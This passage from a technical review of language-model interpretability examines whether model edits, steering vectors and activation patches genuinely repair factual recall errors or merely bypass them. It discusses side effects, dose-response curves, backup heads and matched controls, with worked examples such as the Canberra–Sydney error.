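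Facts about popular subjects were harder to edit consistently. In GPT-J, ROME's score on the logical consequences of an edit was 53.8% for randomly chosen subjects and 5.5% for popular ones, which have more facts that depend on the edited one. Australia would be in the popular group.

The model could often work out the consequences of a new fact. When Cohen and colleagues left LLaMA-7B's weights unchanged and put the new fact in the prompt after the words "Imagine that", the model scored 29 points higher on average than after a ROME edit. Many of ROME's failures therefore come from the edit rather than a lack of reasoning ability.

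Most RippleEdits tests of older facts insert a false answer, which conflicts with other things the model has learned. Correcting a real error should cause fewer conflicts, so these tests may overstate the damage from such a repair. For example, a model that gives Sydney as Australia's capital may already have learned that the country's parliament is in Canberra.

### Letting the edited model finish its answer

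For *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) collected 19,249 questions from three question-answering datasets and edited each model to correct its real errors on them. Averaged across six editing methods, Llama-2-7B-chat then correctly answered only 38.5% of the questions it had previously got wrong, whereas editing papers had typically reported about 96%. Each edit started from the original model, and side effects on unrelated questions were small.

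Two features of the usual test explain much of the gap. The first is teacher forcing, which supplies the correct earlier tokens at every step. If the answer is "Horacio Coppola" and the model starts with another name, the test still gives it "Horacio" and checks whether "Coppola" comes next. The second is that the test cuts the output off at the length of the correct answer, which hides anything the model would have written afterwards.

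When the researchers let an edited Llama-3-8B generate text until it stopped on its own, ROME's success rate fell from 95.4% to 47.8%. Some edited models kept repeating "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", and others added false statements after the right answer. The edit did not cause all of this, because a base model often keeps writing after it has answered a question. With task instructions in the prompt, the drop was smaller, from 78.3% to 55.6%.

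Editing can also damage how a model handles negation. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, edited models to say that the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue is English, then gave them the prompt "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". The models often continued with "English". Across 2,000 CounterFact edits made to Llama-3-8B with AlphaEdit, the new answer appeared 95.6% of the time after the original prompt and 73.1% of the time after the negated one.

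They conclude that edits link the subject to the new answer regardless of the words between them. The test would be more convincing with a comparison to unedited models, which may also give the usual answer after "is not". The problem also varies by dataset. On Wiki-CounterFact, the nine methods they tested in Llama produced the new answer after negated prompts only 4% to 8% of the time, even though the paper describes all nine as collapsing on all four datasets.

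### Hundreds or thousands of edits

Small side effects add up when a model is edited repeatedly. In *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024) successively applied up to 1,000 CounterFact edits to the same model. In GPT-J, almost every new ROME edit succeeded at first, but scores on facts about similar subjects declined steadily and the model began to lose earlier edits. Each edit concerned a different subject, so these losses show that the edits affected more than their targets.

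After 100 to 1,000 edits, a single edit disabled the model. It could no longer recall most of the earlier edits or perform standard language tasks. On average, such an edit left the weights about 400 times as far from their original values as a normal edit did.

ROME's original code computed keys inconsistently, which may be part of the problem. Yang and colleagues used a corrected version, but after 1,000 edits, each of their three models still answered only 0.1% of the edited questions correctly. GRACE, which stores edits in a separate module, preserved all the unrelated answers they tested but got only about 2% of the edited questions right.

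AlphaEdit tries to prevent this damage mathematically. Researchers first collect keys (neuron activations) for knowledge they want to preserve, then compute a matrix P that turns each of these keys into zero. If k₀ is a preserved key and Δ is the change needed for the new facts, the edited block returns

(W + ΔP)k₀ = Wk₀ + Δ(Pk₀) = Wk₀

The block's output for k₀ therefore stays the same, however large Δ is. This guarantee covers only the keys the researchers collected. For example, *Moir* tested AlphaEdit on Qwen3 and found that maths and coding scores fell to nearly zero when the preserved keys came from the usual Wikipedia text. A different set of statistics kept both scores near their original levels.

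Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed that AlphaEdit works well for 2,000 edits. In Llama-3-8B, the new answer was more probable than the old one for 99.3% of the edits. But the score for similar subjects fell from 89.5% to 69.0%, so even at this scale the edits affected knowledge that the method should have protected.

At 5,000 edits, the success rate was 48% to 49% in all four models tested. A model with no preference between the old and new answers would score about 50%, so this result is consistent with the models having lost both. However, GPT-J's success rate was back at 97.8% after 10,000 edits. This recovery and the almost identical drops in four different models make it plausible that the 5,000-edit measurement was faulty. The researchers leave open whether the recovery is real.

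The decline in general ability is clearer. After 10,000 edits, Llama-3-8B's score on the knowledge test MMLU had fallen from about 0.6 to 0.1, and its score on yes-or-no reading questions from over 0.8 to below 0.1. Its ability to distinguish requests it should refuse from harmless ones also dropped sharply after about 5,000 edits.

Several newer papers report much less damage. In *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025) found that repeated edits make the edited matrix grow until its layer contributes far too much to the output. Using a method that limits this growth and stops optimizing each edit early, they made 10,000 edits without lowering performance on other tasks. *EngramEdit* (2026) changes selected entries in a memory indexed by short word sequences. After 5,000 edits, the model kept over 96% of its average score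 on six tasks, though its score on one of them dropped more.

Other methods add a memory module, as *MEMOIR* (2025) did for 15,000 edits, or train the model more broadly. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) added a training objective that protects the general quality of the model's text. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) taught new facts through stories and found no loss on MMLU and only a modest loss of earlier edits.

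These results show that repairs don't always cause severe damage, but a benchmark average could stay stable despite errors about the edited subjects. Low damage alone also doesn't support a diagnosis, because a separate memory can override a wrong answer without changing much else, wherever the original fault was.

### Steering on questions the model had right

Steering vectors leave the weights unchanged, but they can act on every prompt. *SteeringSafety* (2025) measured what else changes when researchers steer models away from hallucination. Successful steering usually had small side effects. But steering against one type of hallucination, answers that contradict the supplied text, caused large swings in implicit bias and political views in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. In one case, it also made the model comply with some harmful requests.

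A repair can appear to work because of a side effect. *Mitigating Entangled Steering in Large Vision-Language Models for Hallucination Reduction* (2026) found that steering made models end their image descriptions early. A shorter description mentions fewer objects, so it is less likely to mention one that isn't there. To rule this out, researchers would need to compare errors at equal length or count the correct details that the shorter descriptions leave out.

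Steering can also fail to fix any errors, in which case any answer it breaks is a net loss. In *Detection Without Correction* (2026), researchers steered seven models along directions that predicted hallucinations, at six strengths each, and corrected no errors.

Yet Aghzal and colleagues fixed 85% of their web agent's errors with the same kind of direction. The tasks probably explain the difference, because the agent could read the valid actions in its prompt, whereas a model that has failed to recall a fact has no answer in its prompt to copy. But when the researchers changed the format of the action list, the agent's fix rate fell to 58%, while the break rate stayed at 7%.

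### What the damage says about the diagnosis

A diagnosis can be correct even if the repair breaks right answers, because the blamed component may serve many facts. If one head extracts the capitals of both Australia and Canada, changing it to correct one capital can make the other wrong. ROME's edits also affect the outputs for similar keys. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) attributes side effects mainly to correlations between the model's internal representations, which may not match the connections people expect.

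A repair can cause damage because the researchers changed the right component too much or because they changed the wrong one. If they changed the wrong one, the repair also makes few genuine corrections.

A dose-response curve helps tell these cases apart. Researchers repeat the intervention at several strengths and record the fix and break rates at each. The table gives the results for the web agent's best steering vector. The last column applies the break-even formula with 67.4% of actions valid at the start.

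| Strength | Fix rate | Break rate | Change in valid actions (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 43.9% | 0.0% | +14.3 |
| 20 | 75.6% | 3.1% | +22.6 |
| 40 | 85.4% | 7.0% | +23.1 |
| 60 | 48.8% | 30.2% | −4.4 |
| 80 | 0.0% | 96.9% | −65.3 |

Much of the damage at the two highest strengths comes from steering too strongly, since weaker steering fixed more errors and broke far fewer valid actions. A strength of 20 gave almost the same net gain as 40 with less than half the break rate. The percentages are consistent with a test on only 41 errors and 129 valid actions, so small differences mean little.

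Amplifying one head in layer 25 together with the MLP block in layer 20 gave a very different curve. Tripling their outputs fixed 2.7% of errors and broke 9.6% of valid actions. At five times the normal output, the rates were 1.1% and 73.6%, and at ten times they were 0.2% and 100%. Stronger amplification broke more valid actions and fixed fewer errors, which suggests that these components were the wrong target or that amplification was the wrong change.

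Any large enough change will break a model, so testing whether damage is specific to a component requires a matched control as well as the curve. Each pair below is a fix rate and a break rate.

| Explanation (invented numbers) | Blamed component, half strength | Blamed component, full strength | Random components, full strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| The edit was too strong | 38% / 1% | 40% / 12% | 3% / 11% |
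| The component serves many facts | 20% / 10% | 40% / 20% | 3% / 2% |
| The component was the wrong one | 2% / 6% | 3% / 12% | 3% / 11% |

If the edit was too strong, a random change of the same size does about as much damage, and halving the edit removes most of the damage but few of the corrections. If the component is used for many facts, corrections and damage rise together as the edit gets stronger, and the random change does much less damage. The broken answers should also be mostly ones that depend on the component, such as other countries' capitals. If the component was the wrong one, the edit corrects no more errors than the random change does.

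Aghzal and colleagues had no random control, but they compared two sets of ten heads at the same strength, halving the same three MLP blocks each time. The heads they chose for their causal effect on valid actions fixed 4.5% of errors and broke 4.6% of valid actions. The heads whose attention differed most between valid and hallucinated actions fixed 6.3% and broke 2.5%. The choice of heads therefore seems to matter, though the two sets also came from different depths.

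Dose-response curves can be misleading when samples are small or steering turns the model's output into gibberish. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) steered Llama-3.1-8B in both directions along a vector meant to control wrong answers. The error rate was 53% without steering, 78% at a strength of −1 and 80% at +1, but only 55% at −2. The rise in both directions suggests that steering disrupted the model rather than controlled its errors. Each rate was based on 60 answers and had a standard error of about 6.5 points. Responses were scored by their similarity to reference answers, which is unreliable when the response is gibberish.

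*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) reduces this problem by first finding how strongly each steering vector can be applied before the text degrades. It then measures how much every other behaviour changes per unit of strength within that range. The same procedure would give a factual repair one slope for corrected errors and another for each kind of damage, using only text coherent enough to grade.

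## Tests that separate a repaired fault from a bypassed one

A repair can correct many answers and break few while leaving the original fault in place. A wrong diagnosis has few ways to pass five tests used together.

| Test | Use on the Canberra error | Mistake it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction before the repair | Name the component, how it failed and which answers should change | Fitting the explanation to whichever repair worked |
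| Removal and restoration at the same component | Swap the head's activation between a failed and a successful run, in both directions | Blaming a component that can carry the answer but isn't needed for it |
| Matched controls | Make an equal change to similar heads | Crediting the head with an effect that any equal change has |
| Held-out facts | Try capitals that played no part in finding the head or fitting the repair | Mistaking an inserted answer for better recall |
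| Intermediate steps | Check that enrichment and extraction also return to normal | Mistaking a bypass for a repair |

### A prediction that can fail

A researcher who tries many repairs can always find an explanation for the one that worked. Writing down the prediction before trying any repairs prevents this, if the prediction is specific enough to be wrong. It should name the fact and its wordings, the kind of component, how many components the researcher may change, the intervention, and the result that would count as success.

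The word "located" should also be defined, because researchers use it when they can read information from a component, when changing the component's activity changes the answer, or when changing its weights rewrites the fact. Evidence for one of these is weak evidence for the others. In GPT-J, for example, tracing scores hardly predicted where edits would succeed.

The claim that a head attends to the wrong word predicts that correcting its attention weights will restore "Canberra" and that restoring the early MLP blocks will not. Saying only that the head is responsible for the error predicts very little, because it doesn't specify what the head does wrong.

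### Swapping activations in both directions

Suppose the model answers "Canberra" to one wording of a question and "Sydney" to another. A researcher can restore the blamed head in the failed run, and can also copy the head's activation from the failed run into the successful one, which should bring the error back if the head caused it. This reverse swap removes the head's normal contribution but disrupts the model less than setting the head to zero, because the copied activation comes from a real run.

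| Good activation in the failed run | Failed activation in the successful run | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Corrects the answer | Brings the error back | The difference at this head is enough to explain the error, though it may come from an earlier component |
| Corrects the answer | Changes nothing | The restoration may be a bypass, or a backup may protect the successful run |
| Changes nothing | Brings the error back | The head is needed, but something else probably failed too |
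| Changes nothing | Changes nothing | The diagnosis has no support, unless backups hide the head's role |

Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, scored sets of heads on both removal and recovery. They gave the small model Pythia-410M prompts with different numbers of two symbols and measured how the counts shifted its preference between two answer words. The scores are

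removal = 1 − |effect left after ablation| / |original effect|

recovery = 1 − |original effect − effect of the swap| / |original effect|

The swap replaces the heads' outputs with their averages over prompts with the opposite counts. If the original effect is 2.0 logits and ablation reduces it to 0.3, removal is 0.85. A swap that shifts the output by 1.6 logits has a recovery score of 0.8, and one that overshoots to 3.0 logits has a score of 0.5.

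With one ordering of the symbols, a single head scored 0.91 for removal and 0.97 for recovery, while random heads scored close to zero. But the counts had an effect of only 0.24 logits in this ordering, compared with 1.7 to 3.2 in the others. In another ordering, even 12 heads scored only 0.655 for removal and 0.759 for recovery.

Removal and restoration tests can give different results even at a layer the model uses to answer. Hochman and colleagues found the layer by which Llama 3.1 8B had finished processing a subject such as Angela Merkel. When they replaced the subject's vector with another person's from that layer on, the model lost the right answer in 99.5% of prompts. But when they supplied only the finished vector and left the other person's activations in the earlier layers, the model still failed in 44.5%. In those cases, the answer also depended on information from the subject's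 vector at earlier layers. A failed restoration at one layer is therefore weak evidence that the layer isn't involved.

### Backups that hide a necessary component

The best-documented case of backup heads masking an ablation is in GPT-2 Small, on prompts such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Three attention heads normally help the model predict "Mary" as the next word. Ablating all three lowers the margin of "Mary" over "John" only from 2.57 to 2.29 logits, because the combined contribution of eight backup heads rises from 0.57 to 1.68.

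Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, developed a method for finding such backups. It measures the effect of ablating each head twice and ranks the heads by the increase:

growth = (effect once the main heads are gone) − (effect in the intact model)

Suppose that ablating a head changes the output by 0.02 in the intact model and by 0.60 after the main heads are removed. The head's growth is the difference, 0.58. An irrelevant head would score about zero, and so would a head that matters equally in both conditions. The second measurement is essential because a fully dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant head in every single-head measurement of the intact model, as Gong and colleagues prove.

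The method distinguished the eight known backups from other heads with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact model. As a control, the researchers generated 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that most closely matched the main heads in depth, damage to the task and size of the change to the output. When they ablated these sets instead of the main heads, the AUROC was 0.40. The backups therefore respond to the loss of the main heads, not to any disturbance of similar size.

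Next, the researchers ablated the main heads while freezing the eight top-ranked heads at their normal outputs, so that the frozen heads could not compensate. The margin fell by a further 0.90 logits. Freezing eight random heads instead lowered it by 0.27, though this varied widely between runs. The same procedure would make ablation a fairer test of a head blamed for a recall error, because backup heads could not make up for its loss.

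Results beyond this circuit were weaker. The ranking agreed with measured compensation in 11 of 12 further tests, but average agreement was only 0.12, where 1 is perfect. The researcher also has to supply the main heads, so the method can't check whether the original diagnosis picked the right ones. None of the tests concerned factual recall.

Backup heads also raise a problem for any diagnosis that blames a single head. If other heads can do the same job, we need to explain why they didn't do it on the failing prompt. They may respond to a missing output but not to a wrong one.

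### Dormant pathways and oversized pushes

ROME's edits in GPT-2 XL worked partly through a normally dormant pathway. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* calls this an interpretability illusion and also reports it in GPT-2 Small, on prompts about Mary and John.

Patching a single direction in the MLP block of layer 8 cut the logit difference between the two names by 46.7%, whereas patching the block's entire activation raised it by 8%. As with ROME, the part of the direction that affected the output varied much less between prompts than the part that had no effect. The illusion also appeared when the researchers patched 100 dimensions at once.

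When patching one direction has a larger effect than patching the whole block, that is a warning sign of an illusion, but it does not prove one. Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that such effects can still be meaningful. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that the direction the original researchers considered genuine also had a larger effect than patching the whole state. This can happen without an illusion, because replacing an entire activation makes many changes at once, and some may cancel out.

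The size of the patch also doesn't distinguish a repair from a bypass, because a patch along one direction can activate a dormant pathway even though it is never larger than the full difference between the two runs. A more informative test is whether ordinary prompts ever differ along the part of the direction that affects the output. If they never do, the model doesn't normally use that pathway.

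Tests of oversized steering vectors need control vectors of the same length, and the choice of control matters. In Shih and colleagues' word tasks, a random vector had only about a third as much effect in Qwen as the intended vector, but vectors built from other prompts or tasks did slightly better than the intended one. With only the random control, the intended vector would have looked specific to its task.

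Shih and colleagues also added the vector at its usual layer and subtracted it at a later one. Early subtraction removed the task-specific effect, which should not have happened if the vector had quickly set up a lasting internal state. The effect survived only when they subtracted the vector at late layers, where unrelated vectors also began to influence the answer. In another test, they gave the answers new labels. The unedited models adopted the new labels, but the vector still pushed towards the old ones, though less strongly, so part of its effect was to promote particular words.

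### One success among hundreds of attempts

A repair can also look successful because researchers tried many versions and counted the best. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) studied two-step questions such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the model has to recall John Lennon before it can recall Yoko Ono. The researchers collected questions that a model got wrong despite answering each step correctly on its own. They proposed that the model identifies Lennon too late, when the remaining layers no longer hold the fact about his spouse.

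Back-patching tests whether a model's early layers can supply a fact if given a second chance. The method saves the model's state at a later layer, runs the same prompt again, and inserts the saved state at an earlier layer in the same position. Across six models, it corrected 32% to 66% of the failures.

However, they counted a failure as corrected if any pair of layers produced the right answer. A model with 32 layers has 496 pairs in which the state moves from a later layer to an earlier one. If each of n independent attempts has a chance p of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is

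1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each of 100 independent attempts has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%. With 496 attempts, a 0.1% chance per attempt gives 39%, close to the 38.8% rate in LLaMA 3 8B when the researchers patched the end of the first step.

This calculation doesn't show that the corrections happened by chance. Neighbouring layers hold similar states, so the attempts are not independent, and a random disturbance would rarely produce "Yoko Ono". It might more often produce the name of a country or language, though, so the success rate needs a baseline.

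The same scoring rule can hide damage. Back-patching preserved 100% of the answers that the models originally got right, but an answer counted as preserved if it stayed correct with at least one pair of layers.

Researchers can answer both concerns by using half of the questions to choose one pair of layers, then testing only that pair on the rest, including questions the model already gets right. This measures how often back-patching with a fixed pair fixes wrong answers and how often it breaks right ones. To measure how often the original procedure succeeds by luck, they can make the same number of attempts with states from unrelated questions and count how often at least one produces the right answer. Biran and colleagues leave the choice of layers to future work and don't present back-patching as a practical method.

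Even if a fixed pair of layers worked on new questions, that would not confirm the diagnosis, because running some layers twice might help with any unfinished computation. If the diagnosis is right, back-patching should mainly correct failures in which the intermediate answer, such as Lennon, appears late. The evidence on timing is mixed. When the researchers decoded the models' states, the intermediate answer first appeared later in failures than in successes in four of the six models, but earlier in the other two.

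### New facts and intermediate steps

Rewording a question tests whether a repair reaches the same fact by another route. Asking about a new fact tests whether the blamed component has a general role, and Li and colleagues ran a test of this second kind in the symbol-counting study. They chose eight heads using only the symbol prompts, then ablated them while the model judged which of two claims had more written reports supporting it. Accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 points when they ablated random heads from the same layers.

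If a repair fails on new facts, that counts against the diagnosis only if the diagnosis implies that the repair should work on them. Blaming an extraction head implies this, but blaming a single missing fact does not.

The most direct way to tell a repair from a bypass is to check the intermediate steps. Later layers cannot change what earlier layers have computed at the same token position, so a bypass in a later layer leaves the faulty early step as it was. Repairing the early step should instead return the later steps to normal. In the table, the early MLP block has failed and the attention head works correctly.

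| Run (invented numbers) | Early MLP block's support for "Canberra" | Head's contribution | Margin over "Sydney" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed run | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.8 |
| Restore the head's output | 0.2 | 1.6 | +0.3 |
| Restore the MLP block's output | 1.0 | 1.6 | +0.3 |

Both interventions give "Canberra" with the same margin. After the second one, the head returns to its normal contribution of 1.6 without being changed, so the head was working properly. The MLP block might still have received a bad input, so the researcher should next restore that input and check whether the block recovers too.

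*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026) tested a repair by stages in Gemma 2 2B. The model had to continue word patterns such as A, B, A after seeing examples. Earlier research had identified three groups of attention heads, which turn the words into variables, work out the rule and retrieve the right word. With one example in the prompt, the model was right 17% of the time. Copying the outputs of all three groups from a run with ten examples raised this to 88%.

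Copying only the retrieval heads' outputs raised accuracy to 67%. The two runs used the same words, so these heads may just have carried the answer. Copying the rule heads' outputs from runs with different words is a better test, because an answer carried over from those runs would be wrong. In Llama 3.1 8B, this worked as well as copying from runs with the same words (83% in both cases). In Gemma, it kept about 69% of the effect.

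Wessel then gave Gemma no examples and added a vector averaged from successful runs, scaled up 25 times. Accuracy rose from 1% to 86% on one rule and from 11% to 89% on another. Ablating the retrieval heads cut accuracy to 13% and 29%, so the vector depended on a later stage to produce the word. Ablating the rule heads cut accuracy to 65% on the first rule but left it at 89% on the second, so for the second rule the vector had replaced the work of the rule heads.

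The same check would work for factual repairs that act elsewhere in the model, such as steering vectors. If a vector is supposed to work by restoring a blamed head's function, ablating that head should undo the correction. If the model still answers "Canberra", the vector probably bypasses the head, although a backup component could also be compensating for the ablation.

Two interventions with similar success can make very different internal changes. In Shih and colleagues' move-tracking task, a steering vector produced the intended next state 64% of the time, compared with 80% for their edit to the stored state. But only 6% to 13% of the vector's squared length lay in the part of the activation that stores the state.

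They also inserted a stored state from an earlier run in which the next step had a different result. The model applied the current move to the inserted state in 80% of cases and repeated the result from the earlier run in 20%. A similar test for recall would insert a restored vector for "Australia" into a question about a different attribute and check whether the answer follows the new question.

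### Several circuits for one behaviour

Passing these tests is harder to interpret if several mechanisms fit the model's behaviour equally well. Researchers usually evaluate a circuit by keeping its connections, replacing the signals outside it with activations from other prompts, and measuring how closely the output matches the full model's. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked whether this score favours whichever of two equal-sized circuits more often gives the full model's answer on new prompts.

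Four automatic methods found circuits for four tasks in pretrained language models. The worse circuit received the better score in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method. Most of these mistakes were small, with an average loss of one or two percentage points. The definition of "better" also relies on replacing outside signals, so it is not an independent measure of the true mechanism.

On a task about completing Python documentation, the published circuit matched the full model's answers 34% of the time, while circuits from one automatic method averaged 37%. Researchers had built a known mechanism into ten other models. One method's circuits beat that mechanism's average in nine of them, by up to 2.5 points, and equaled it in the tenth. A circuit can therefore reproduce a model's answers slightly better than the mechanism known to be there, although the two may still share many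 connections.

Geng and colleagues blame the replaced signals, which give the circuit inputs it doesn't normally receive. They took 100 cases in which the score had ranked the worse circuit above the better one and restored some of the full model's signals. The score then ranked the better circuit higher in 96 of those cases.

This result has a milder form of the problem with back-patching. The researchers tried up to 50 sets of signals per case and counted the case as reversed if any set worked. But they also required the same set to work on new prompts, which removes many lucky successes. When they restored only about 5% of the groups of signals, 72 cases reversed on the original prompts, and 60 of those also reversed on new ones. Replacing the same signals with activations from other prompts, with the same number of attempts, would show how many reversals come merely from changing the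 context.

### Does a diagnosis need a unique location?

Researchers disagree about whether successful edits at other locations count against a diagnosis. Wang and Veitch treat them as a serious problem. On this view, anyone who blames one location has to show that editing it works better than editing others under the same training method, limit on the size of the change and scoring.

Others regard redundancy as part of how these models work. Hochman and colleagues found an alternative set of layers, or route, for recalling the fact in 80.1% of cases in Llama 3.1 8B and 82.7% in Qwen3 8B. In about a third of the prompts, they could combine the start of one route with the end of another. Gong and colleagues argue that explaining a model with backups means describing how the work shifts when a component fails, which no single circuit can do. But Hochman and colleagues say it is unclear whether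 models use the alternative routes in normal runs or whether the routes are left over from training.

Both sides are partly right, because several components may be able to supply "Canberra" even if only one of them failed on this prompt. If changing a different component also corrects the answer, that doesn't refute the diagnosis, but it makes the successful repair weaker evidence for it.

The success rate of matched controls gives a rough measure of how strongly a successful repair supports the diagnosis. Suppose repair always succeeds when the diagnosis is correct, and when it is wrong, repairing the blamed component succeeds no more often than repairing a random one. If repairs of random components succeed at a rate r, a successful repair is 1/r times as likely under the correct diagnosis as under the wrong one.

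| Intervention | Success rate elsewhere | Most that one success can favour the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| ROME edits at other layers of GPT-J, except the last | At least 96% | 1.04 to 1 |
| Trained edits to single random heads in Alpaca | 5 of 24 (21%) | 4.8 to 1 |
| A repair that random components almost never match (invented) | 2% | 50 to 1 |

A repair is more convincing if repairs elsewhere rarely succeed, but its location need not be the only one that works. The fault may also be in more than one place, as in the experiments with invented film credits, where the original model lacked the facts in two places.
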